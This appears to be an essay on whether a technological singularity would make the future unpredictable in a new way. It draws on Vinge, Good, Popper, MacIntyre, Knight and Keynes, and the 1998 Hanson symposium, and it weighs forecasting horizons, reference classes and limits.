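# Is the far future always hard to predict, or does a technological singularity make it harder in a new way?

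## What is claimed about the singularity and prediction

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and the world then begins to change very fast. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence to bring it about, though some look to enhanced brains or to networks of people and computers. "Singularity" has many other senses, but this is the plainest and the one meant here unless another is mentioned.

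Many people who expect a singularity also believe that nobody can foresee what will come after it. The strongest version of this belief is the unknowability claim, that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence. Sceptics answer that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, and that a world with superintelligence is one more distant future. If the unknowability claim is true, nobody has grounds for preferring one way of reaching superintelligence to another, because nobody can tell which leads to a better world.

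### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing, had been Ulam's friend for 25 years. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which life in its familiar form "could not continue". The wording may be Ulam's own, since he does not mark the sentence as a quotation, and he had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam, 1957). The remark also does not concern prediction, since life in its familiar form could end and people could still be able to describe in advance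 what would replace it.

In *Can we survive technology?*, written for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that industrial technology was running out of room on a finite earth, and that by 1980 the resulting crisis would probably have grown far beyond all earlier patterns. He thought nobody could say when or how it would end, or what state of affairs would follow. In another passage, which the Institute for Advanced Study reprints as *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that even smaller technological changes had transformed political and social relationships, that nobody could have worked out those transformations beforehand, and that most first guesses about them had been wrong. His argument does not involve superhuman minds. He thought nuclear weapons and faster communications were enough to make detailed foresight impossible, though he was willing to sketch the likely course of nuclear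 power. This makes him an awkward forerunner to cite for the view that superintelligence poses a special problem for prediction.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, although Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In an early version of the idea, Good (1962) imagined going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one at the level of a baby Newton, which people could educate and then ask to design a larger and far more economical successor. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those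 activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase is still used for this feedback process, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, each generation faster than the last.

Good's argument is about capability and speed. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He also wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society in an unimaginable way, which foreshadows the later debate about prediction but doesn't settle any of it.

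Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, put prediction near the centre of his account of the singularity in a paper he gave to a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The paper circulates as both *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) and *The coming technological singularity*. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued by analogy that if people build something that runs those trials much faster again, the world will enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and people will have to discard their old models.

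His evidence that people already felt the effect came from his own field, science fiction. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a post-human age, as galactic ones once had.

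This testimony is only about writing novels, which need characters and a plot and so have to meet a far harder standard than a useful forecast. Broderick (2012) also observes that the problem rarely silences science-fiction writers. The entry *Singularity* in the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists ways they get around it. Some tell the story through animals or through bystanders whom the change passes by. Others stop before the takeoff or skip over it, as Vinge did in *Marooned in Realtime* by putting his characters in suspended time while the rest of humanity vanished. Both camps can find some support here, because the stories do get written, but largely without showing the superhuman minds directly.

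Vinge himself did not treat the wall as completely opaque. The same essay discusses the world beyond it at length: minds that communicate at very high bandwidth, selves that can copy and merge, human-level machines in servile jobs, and possibly the extinction of the human race. By 2005, in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, he claimed only that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances had been.

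Later writers often credit Vinge with comparing the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. His 1993 symposium essay contains neither "event horizon" nor "black hole". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted thinking about the singularity into schools, and the wiki of the forum LessWrong lists Vinge under "Event Horizon" in its summary of those schools. The comparison also appeared elsewhere. The Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, which Anders Sandberg maintained for supporters of enhancing humans through technology, quotes a glossary that compares the singularity to a black hole on whose far side no light can fall. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) presents the comparison quite seriously, with the claim that people can no more foresee what follows a singularity than see into a black hole from outside.

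The event horizon is a slightly misleading image for a technological singularity. Known physics can describe an object crossing an event horizon, although an outside observer receives no signal from it afterwards. The known laws fail only at or near the singularity inside. The horizon therefore represents missing information, whereas Vinge claimed that the old rules would stop applying.

### Which sense of the word is about prediction

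In the 1990s Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found three ideas in how people used the word "singularity". Transcension is when human beings become something completely different, through augmentation or by moving their minds into computers. The inflexion point is the moment on an S-shaped curve of progress when growth is fastest and starts to slow. The prediction horizon is the date after which the world is too strange for people of today to predict or understand much of it.

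Only the prediction horizon is defined in terms of prediction. Transcension is a claim about what becomes of people, and it would be the same transformation whether or not anyone had described it accurately beforehand. Change slows after the inflexion point, so forecasting should, if anything, get easier.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gave a longer list of nine senses of "singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a shift to new forms of organisation, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time (as in some growth equations, though he found few if any people who thought this plausible in the real world). Again, only one sense, the prediction horizon, mentions foresight. He associated it with Vinge, but noted that Vinge's essay uses several meanings at once.

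It is a mistake to combine the different senses of "singularity". If unpredictability is part of what the word means, then "the singularity is unpredictable" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) avoid this by defining the singularity as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This rightly leaves open whether anyone can predict what happens after those events. Yudkowsky noticed that the strong forms of the different ideas also conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like is denying that such AI makes the future unpredictable.

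### What a forecast can be unsure of

People who call the future uncertain may mean that they do not know when something will happen, or that they do not know what the world will be like afterwards. Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. Engineers cannot name the year of the next earthquake on a well-studied fault, but they have a fair idea which buildings will fall. The date of an election is usually known in advance, while the new government's conduct is hard to predict. How quickly confidence falls as forecasts reach further ahead is a separate question. A forecaster may be confident about next year, less confident about the next decade and barely confident at all about the next century.

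Vinge's essay has an example of each. On timing, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is a fuzzy prediction, one that spreads its probability widely or gives only coarse outlines, which is not a flaw. On the aftermath, he asked what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two, and answered that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind. His example of fading confidence is science-fiction writers, who found that the point beyond which they could not foresee the future had moved from millions of years away to a few decades away.

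The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Good's missed date shows that he judged timing poorly, but it doesn't bear directly on the claim that the future after a singularity is unknowable. A late singularity could leave that future just as unpredictable, or just as predictable, as one that came on time.

A prediction horizon, in a stricter sense than Sandberg's, is the distance ahead beyond which forecasts on a given question do no better than a stated simple baseline. For rain, the baseline could be the average for the time of year. A forecast for tomorrow beats that average, but a forecast for a given day three months off does not, so the horizon lies somewhere in between. Horizons differ between questions, and astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead. The claim that "nobody can predict the world after superintelligence" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which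 feature of that world is being predicted and what baseline the forecasts must beat.

Forecasters often get their probabilities from a reference class, the set of past cases they use to judge how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. An insurer pricing cover for a wooden house, for example, looks at how often wooden houses have burned. Without a suitable class, or a well-tested theory to take its place, a forecaster may face deep uncertainty, in which nobody can give well-founded probabilities. Economists also call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. A fifteenth-century scribe would have had no basis for estimating the odds that printing would help to split the Church. Roulette doesn't involve this kind of uncertainty, because the player knows the odds and is unsure only of the result.

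Much of the dispute over the singularity is about its reference class, the set of past events it should be compared to. In a talk, Vinge (2005) compared it to the printing press, agriculture and fire, then to the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and suggested that the last was perhaps the closest match. Historians can study how well people foresaw the consequences of earlier inventions, but no one was around to forecast the rise of humankind. If that is the only comparable event, there are no past forecasts from which to calculate a success rate.

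### Three answers

One possible answer is that a future with superintelligence is as hard to predict as any other future equally far away. If so, forecasts should become less accurate at the usual rate the further ahead they look, with no sudden drop when superintelligence arrives. Forecasts made before earlier upheavals should also have failed about as badly as forecasts that extend past this one. Von Neumann's complaint about first guesses fits this view. So does a suggestion, reported in the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted today's life of phones and networks, and that some version of the singularity has therefore already happened.

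A difference of degree means that a singularity brings more of the ordinary uncertainty, or brings it sooner, from the same causes. More inventions appear, they combine in more ways, and people have less time to watch one change before the next arrives. Suppose that in ordinary times forecasts about how people earn their living beat the baseline for thirty years ahead. If superintelligence packs thirty years of change into three, they should beat it for only three years. Forecasts would then reach fewer years ahead but still cover the same amount of change.

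If the singularity makes prediction harder in a new way, the forecasting horizon would shrink by more than faster change alone can explain. In the example, it might shrink to one year, two years shorter than pace alone would make it. The singularity would have introduced a cause of uncertainty that ordinary futures lack, usually said to be that minds whose thinking human forecasters cannot reproduce would make the decisions shaping the world. One would then expect forecasts to become much worse on questions that depend on what a superintelligence wants or invents, but only slightly worse on questions that physics settles. More data from human history would do little to help. The 2016 definition makes this kind of claim when it describes a discontinuity in what people can know. In support, it cites Sandberg's remark that a tiny gain in problem-solving and coordination was enough for humans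 to leave the other apes far behind. That is good evidence that small differences between minds can have enormous effects, but it leaves open whether those effects also prevent prediction.

The claim that a singularity makes the future harder to predict in a new way is weaker than the claim that it makes the future unknowable. Someone can think a singularity adds a new cause of uncertainty and still think many questions about the future can be answered, which was roughly Vinge's view by 2005. The kind of uncertainty may also depend on the question, so that the date of superintelligence is uncertain in the ordinary way but its politics are uncertain in a new way.

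Hyper-futurity is a convenient label for a future that differs in kind from ordinary futures in how far it escapes prediction. Missed dates, wild disagreement among experts and the feeling of staring at a blank come with any distant future, so they are not signs of anything new. A separate explanation is needed only for a loss of foresight that remains after allowing for both the distance and the pace of change. Anyone proposing one would have to name a cause that starts with superintelligence and was absent when printing or nuclear weapons arrived. They would also have to say in advance which questions become unpredictable and which do not, because a cause that could be cited after any failed prediction would not explain why that prediction failed.

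## Philosophical arguments that every future is uncertain

Anyone who says that a singularity adds nothing new needs to explain why the ordinary future is hard to predict. Philosophers and economists have offered several explanations. Aristotle asked whether statements about the future are already true. Karl Popper attributed the difficulty to the growth of knowledge, and John Maynard Keynes attributed it to the lack of any basis for calculating the odds. These obstacles may not all get worse the further ahead one looks.

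### Whether there is a truth to know yet

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle used the example of a sea-fight that may or may not happen tomorrow. Suppose every statement about the future is already either true or false. If it is already true that there will be a fight, Aristotle reasoned, the fight cannot fail to happen. If it is already false, no fight can happen. The same would be true of every other event, so nothing would happen by chance and nobody would have any reason to deliberate about what to do.

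Aristotle thought this conclusion impossible because deliberation affects what happens. While a coat is whole, it could still be cut in half, or it could wear out first. He argued that a sea-fight must either happen or not happen tomorrow, but that neither outcome is necessary. Until the matter is settled, one of the two statements may be more likely than the other, but neither is "actually true or actually false".

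Scholars have never agreed on what the argument is or whether it works, as Lopes dos Santos points out in *Temporal truth and bivalence* (2023). On the reading he finds most natural, a statement can become true at a certain time, and some statements about the future are not yet true or false. Many commentators have resisted this reading out of charity, since it has Aristotle giving up a basic law of logic. Aristotle's chapter contains some support for both sides. In Anscombe's translation in *Aristotle and the Sea Battle* (1956), it begins by stating the law for "what is and for what has come about", which leaves out the future. But Aristotle also writes that one of the two statements about the sea-fight must be true and the other false, and that people just cannot say which.

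A common modern objection is that the argument for fatalism confuses two claims. Necessarily, if "there will be a fight" is true, there will be a fight, but it doesn't follow that if the statement is true, the fight is necessary. In symbols, □(T → F) does not entail T → □F, where T means that the statement is true, F that the fight happens, and □ "necessarily". A fatalist can reply that if the statement was true yesterday, its truth is now a fact about the past, which nobody can change. That reply works only if "it was true yesterday that there would be a fight" describes yesterday, rather than being an indirect way to describe tomorrow.

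Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute. Even if it is already true or false that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, an admiral may not know which. If it is not yet true or false, he can still see two fleets closing on each other and judge that a battle is likely. The argument also applies to events at any distance in the future. Aristotle's example is one day away, and he says it would make no difference if someone had made the prediction ten thousand years beforehand.

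In *The Art of Conjecture*, the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel started from a similar contrast between *facta*, things already done, and *futura*, things yet to come. People can know the past but can't change it. They can partly shape the future, but because it holds only possibilities, "knowledge of the future" is strictly speaking a contradiction in terms. He called the possible futures that someone can trace forward from the present *futuribles*.

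De Jouvenel did not conclude that forecasting was hopeless. *The Art of Conjecture*, which grew out of two seminar reports of 1962 and 1963, served as a programme for a team of intellectuals, also called Futuribles, and draws heavily on demographic and economic forecasting. His contrast also depends on a strict use of the word "knowledge". By that standard nobody knows that the sun will rise tomorrow, so the contrast can't explain why eclipses are easy to predict and elections are hard. It does show that the person making a forecast sometimes decides the outcome. For example, a minister forecasting whether the country will have a new railway in ten years is partly predicting her own decisions.

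### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, wanted to prove something much stronger. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that history follows laws or rhythms which allow people to predict its course. He called this belief historicism, and Marx was his chief example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface, where it has five steps:

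1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, a science that would do for societies what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a science, collapses.

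Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history. McDonough gives antibiotics as an example. In the preface, which the blog ayjay quotes, Popper adds that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept this premise. It only requires that ideas affect history, whatever produced them.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's short defence of that step was that if human knowledge grows at all, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He did claim to have a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that tried to predict the answer it will reach next year would have to work out that answer, so it would already have the answer by the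 time it finished the prediction. Popper extended this to whole societies of predictors working together. The extension matters because one scientist might well foresee what another is about to find, but no scientist is outside the human race to foresee its discoveries in the same way.

McDonough explains the premise differently, through Popper's belief that the world is not deterministic. Popper compared orderly systems to clocks and disorderly ones to clouds, and thought the world was far more cloudlike than physicists had supposed. Relying on this belief makes the argument weaker than it needs to be. A determinist would reject indeterminism, but the point about self-prediction would still apply to a machine in a deterministic world.

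McDonough uses Malthus to illustrate how unpredictable knowledge makes history unpredictable. Malthus expected population to outrun the food supply, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control, and the mass starvation did not come. According to McDonough, Marx's forecast had a further problem, because publishing his account of how capitalism would destroy itself gave capitalists new knowledge that they could use to avoid the revolution. A forecast can fail in this second way without any scientific discovery, because people react to the forecast itself.

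Popper thought some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast that particular tax cuts will produce growth of 2–3% over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. In a 1948 lecture, Popper said that long-range prophecies can be derived from such conditional predictions only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is like that, but he thought modern societies were not.

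### MacIntyre and the wheel

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's idea with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, finding words for a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

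One argument is that nobody can predict a radically new idea before someone has it, because predicting an invention requires describing it. Describing a radically new idea in enough detail means having the idea, which is the main part of inventing it. MacIntyre counted this as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The other three were that people cannot predict their own decisions before making them, that they keep trying to outguess each other, and that trivial accidents can have large effects.

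MacIntyre had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social events cannot be explained scientifically, because scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that they lack. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, objecting that it would make social science impossible. Her objection has some force against the sweeping form of the claim. By *After Virtue*, MacIntyre himself acknowledged that people can predict many things about each other, from timetables to the fact that more people catch colds in winter.

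Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought that unpredictability was the wrong place to start. He argued that many human events are unpredictable because they consist partly of how the people involved interpret what they are doing. For example, two people who sign a paper and exchange rings are getting married only if they and those around them have the idea of marriage. A forecaster who lacked that idea could predict the signatures and the rings but would still miss the marriage. On Taylor's account, a forecast can fail without any new science or technology, because people come to understand themselves in terms that the forecaster did not have.

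### What someone can foresee about a discovery

Popper claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that the course of history is unpredictable. *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay in Mises Wire, argues that this logic is empty. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then by definition nobody has any of it now. But that doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. In the same way, a professor can't prove that an exam contains questions his students will get wrong by pointing out that nobody knows the answers they don't know.

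This objection is fair, but it weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to. Popper's claim was conditional on the growth of knowledge, and the essayist is willing to bet that history will depend on things nobody knows yet, so everyone in the dispute accepts that surprises are coming. But Popper can't call his argument purely logical, because it takes evidence from the past to show that knowledge keeps growing and keeps affecting history.

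The essayist's other, more serious objection is that even if nobody can know the whole future course of history, somebody might know parts of it, possibly including the fall of capitalism. If we can't predict new knowledge, it follows only that we can't predict the features of history that new knowledge can change. A Londoner in 1800 could not have predicted antiseptics or X-rays, but he could have correctly predicted that nobody then living would see 1950. He needed to know only that no medical discovery was likely to extend human life that far. The Malthus example has the same gap. Malthus could not have described the later improvements in farming, but it was logically possible for him to expect some.

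Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are stronger against predicting what a discovery will contain than against predicting when it will come, how fast discoveries of its kind will arrive, or what limits they must obey. But even on content they face a possible counterexample. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his periodic table to describe several elements that no one had found. He predicted that one of them, which he called eka-aluminium, would have an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which closely matches that description. A defender of Popper could reply that Mendeleev already had the knowledge in 1871 and that the later discovery only confirmed it. But then any successful prediction of a discovery would count as an early discovery, and no case could count against the rule, which is the Mises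 Wire complaint again.

Television is a better test, because people foresaw it before they could make it. The Mises Wire essay mentions such predictions from the beginning of the twentieth century, and some were quite specific. In a 1908 letter to *Nature*, the Scottish engineer Alan Campbell Swinton proposed using cathode-ray tubes at both the sending and receiving ends. He added that perhaps no light-sensitive effect then known would work, and that somebody might have to discover one. He could describe the purpose and general layout of television, and identify what might still have to be discovered. The wheel argument doesn't rule out this kind of forecast, because it applies only to the missing discovery.

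In 1945, the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described satellites that would circle the earth once a day, staying above one spot to relay radio signals. Engineers put the first satellite into such an orbit over the equator in 1964. Clarke had expected crews to live on board, with rockets bringing their supplies. He could work out the orbit from known physics, but he didn't foresee the coming changes in electronics that would make crews unnecessary.

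MacIntyre could say, as many people do, that Clarke invented the communications satellite. Even so, nobody yet knew in 1945 whether anyone would launch one, and Clarke could make an ordinary forecast about that. Similarly, once the man in the Stone Age has described the wheel, he can no longer predict that someone will think of it, but he can predict carts. These arguments therefore do not prove von Neumann's separate claim that nobody could have worked out the social effects of earlier technologies. People can have an invention in front of them for decades and still guess wrongly about what it will do.

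How well we can predict the date of an invention or achievement seems to depend on how much remains to be discovered. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year, without knowing which element would sustain one. He had no good way to predict when the first reactor would be built, because that depended on a discovery that chemists in Berlin made only at the end of 1938. By contrast, when President Kennedy set the end of the 1960s as the deadline for landing a man on the moon, engineers already understood the physics, and most of what remained was design, testing and money. The landing came in 1969. An argument that new ideas are unpredictable therefore applies much more to Szilard's date than to Kennedy's.

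A forecast of how fast technology will improve depends even less, at least in principle, on knowing what will be invented. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for another ten years. He did not have to describe the manufacturing methods that would make this possible. No logical argument rules out such a forecast or guarantees that it will be right. Popper insisted that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a science-fiction novelist makes a similar point about Moore's law, which he takes to be the straightest stretch of an S-shaped curve.

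Popper's distinction also counts against some believers in the singularity. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone accuses futurists such as Ray Kurzweil of treating exponential growth as a law of history and presenting their prophecies as science. Perone says he is criticizing only the status people claim for the predictions, not the predictions themselves. That seems right, because Popper's argument gives no reason to think that Kurzweil's dates are wrong. It is, however, a good reason not to treat a curve through past data as a law of motion.

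Predictions about limits hold up best. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern terms the limit is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 62.5% of that heat into work. The same limit applies to every gas turbine built since, though Carnot never saw one. Popper did not object to this kind of prediction. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he wrote that one can express any law of nature as a statement that something cannot happen.

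A forecast that something is impossible is only as secure as the reason for it. The novelist in Scientific American applies the rule "what can't happen, won't happen" to interstellar travel, which he thinks is impossible because of cosmic radiation and because human bodies depend so closely on the earth's microbes. Those are obstacles for people as they now are, in ships of the kind engineers now imagine, and new knowledge might remove them. Carnot's limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on the design of the engine. Popper's argument applies in full to any reason that amounts to "nobody knows how".

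### Risk, uncertainty and "we simply do not know"

Forecasters more often want the probability of an event than a definite prediction, and they can give it a 30% chance without knowing whether it will happen. The American economist Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that for some questions not even a probability is available.

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) separates three ways of arriving at a probability. People can calculate it from symmetry, as with a fair die, or count past cases, as insurers do with fires. The third way is to estimate it by judgment, which is often necessary in business because a decision is too unlike earlier ones to have a valid reference class. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory estimates how it will turn out, and perhaps judges how far to trust that estimate, but he cannot check either against a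 record of similar cases. Knight called measurable chances "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for decisions like this one. He used the difference to explain profit. Firms can insure against risk or treat it as a regular cost, as a champagne maker does with burst bottles, so on his theory profit is what people earn for bearing the uncertainty that nobody will insure.

In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, Keynes listed matters he considered uncertain: the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years later, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in the social system of 1970. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability about these, and that "we simply do not know." He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain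 and the weather only moderately so.

Keynes's list includes both near and distant events. When he published the article in 1937, a European war was about two and a half years away and 1970 was thirty-three years away. Yet he thought life expectancy, a forecast over decades, was fairly safe. Predictability seems to depend on whether there are many similar cases and whether whatever produced them is still at work. Actuaries have millions of deaths to count, but in 1937 there had been only one war like the one people feared, and the countries involved had changed a good deal since.

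Many statisticians and economists reject the distinction. You can always ask a person at what odds he would bet on a European war, and his answer will behave like a probability if he avoids bets that are certain to lose him money. Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of this view in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His argument shows that people can always have probabilities, but not that those probabilities are any good, and Keynes's complaint was about their basis. In 1937, two well-informed people could have offered very different odds on war, each set consistent, with no body of evidence to settle the disagreement.

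Still, "we simply do not know" is too strong if it means that people knew nothing. Even when they could not calculate a probability, they could make rough predictions. Keynes's readers could be quite sure, for example, that copper would still have a price in 1957 and would cost less than gold. Keynes also observed that people have to act anyway, and that they rely on conventions, such as assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience justifies, or going along with what everybody else seems to think.

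### Whether distance makes it worse

None of these arguments depends on superintelligence, or even on computers, so a sceptic about the singularity can use them. But they may not explain why the distant future should be harder to predict than the near future. Aristotle's argument applies equally to a sea battle tomorrow and one in ten thousand years, and MacIntyre's wheel would be just as impossible to predict ten days before its invention. Knight and Keynes attribute uncertainty to a lack of comparable cases, which can affect predictions at any range. Taken alone, these arguments show that uncertainty is always present, but not that it grows with time, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about the far future.

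McDonough says that economists might predict the effects of a stimulus over the next few years with some confidence, but not ten years ahead, and certainly not fifty or a hundred. This loss of confidence over time is surely right, but it doesn't follow from Popper's five steps. We have to add that discoveries keep coming and that each has some chance of upsetting the forecast. If, for illustration, that chance were 2% in any year, independent of other years, the forecast would have about a 67% chance of surviving twenty years and about a 13% chance of surviving a hundred. The actual yearly chance would have to be estimated from history, since Popper's logic doesn't supply it, and it would differ greatly between questions, being practically zero for the date of an eclipse.

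With that addition, Popper's argument is relevant to a singularity. If discoveries came faster but were otherwise of the same sort, they would upset forecasts proportionately sooner, which is a difference of degree. This wouldn't require a mind that people can't understand, since a very large increase in the number of human scientists could have the same effect.

The future is already hard to predict, but it could become harder, because ordinary uncertainty isn't total. People can foresee limits, some rates, some dates and the outlines of some inventions, and they could lose any of this foresight. To show that a singularity would take away no more of it than faster discovery would, a sceptic needs evidence about superintelligence in particular, which arguments about every future cannot provide.

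Popper meant his proof about self-prediction to hold for calculating machines of any complexity. If it is sound, a superintelligence could not foresee its own future discoveries, just as Malthus could not foresee modern farming. Human forecasters might face a further obstacle if predicting a better mind requires being one, but Popper's proof doesn't show whether it does.

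## Arguments that superhuman minds make the future unknowable

Popper's proof is about a mind trying to predict its own discoveries. Someone forecasting the world after a singularity has to predict minds much better than his own, which Vinge thought was a new and much worse problem. The fullest argument about it took place in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped technology would let them outgrow human limits. Hanson published 15 of the messages, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), alongside the comments.

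Vinge wrote that in earlier conversations, people had most often doubted that anyone could build a machine with a mind equal to a human's. The commentators most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### What "unknowable" would have to mean

Hanson and Nielsen both quoted Vinge as saying that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable". Bostrom thought this combined three independent claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that someone will create superintelligence, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. He was willing to suppose that the first two were true, but still doubted the third. He also pointed out that the third is a strong claim, because it means that people cannot get knowledge of the world after the singularity, not only that they have little now.

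Bostrom argued that anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. His argument suggests that few people believe it, though the claim could still be true. Vinge doesn't seem to have believed it. In *The coming technological singularity* he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions and could bring the change about in less harmful ways, though he admitted that it might not be obvious how.

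In a message to the list that July, Leitl (1998) said he thought it harmful to assume that anyone could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because this would give people a "mirage" of sensible planning. He had a point about overconfidence, but forecasters can guard against it by making fuzzy predictions. Planners who have only fuzzy predictions can still favour options that do tolerably well across many of them, which they could not do if they knew nothing about the future.

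Nielsen argued that people can predict an event to some extent if they can judge some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, for example, but the information available beforehand made Clinton much more likely to win than Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no such judgments about a world run by superhuman machines.

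This standard is easy to meet, and whether a forecast meets it can depend on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. Suppose he considers only "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", and gives each a probability of one half. If he then divides survival into four varieties and gives all five outcomes equal probability, the chance of survival rises to 80%, although he has learned nothing. Pollsters in the election had two serious candidates to consider and a long record of earlier elections to learn from, while a forecaster of the world after superintelligence has no agreed list of outcomes and no such record.

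Nielsen's better examples came from physics. If special relativity is right, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can make perfect copies of unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, which suggests that people may find further limits on superintelligence by working out the consequences of what they already know. Nielsen also named a computing problem, Succinct Circuit Value, which he said no classical or quantum computer could solve efficiently. This has been proved for ordinary deterministic computers. Most experts would expect it to hold for quantum computers too, but nobody has proved that.

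Vinge had once speculated that superhuman minds could reach any goal that people could state and whose success they could measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. A few things are therefore knowable about the world after superintelligence, and the unknowability claim is false if taken literally. This is a minor objection, as Nielsen more or less admitted. He was not sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is what most people want to know.

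### The goldfish

Vinge argued mainly by analogy that superhuman minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. He was still using the analogy ten years after the exchange. In a 2008 interview that appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

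The analogy works only if a superhuman mind is more than a fast human one. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs at high speed. If it thought a million times faster than we do, it would get through a year's thinking in about half a minute. Nobody could keep up with it, but its thoughts would be familiar in kind. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. If not, minds can differ in ways other than speed, and extra time will not make up for those differences.

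Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. In his view, the best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but are restricted systems, and humans became general ones when they acquired language. A general mind can understand what another mind is like if it knows enough about minds, and Hanson thought that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. He expected no wall blocking our view of the future, which he said "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

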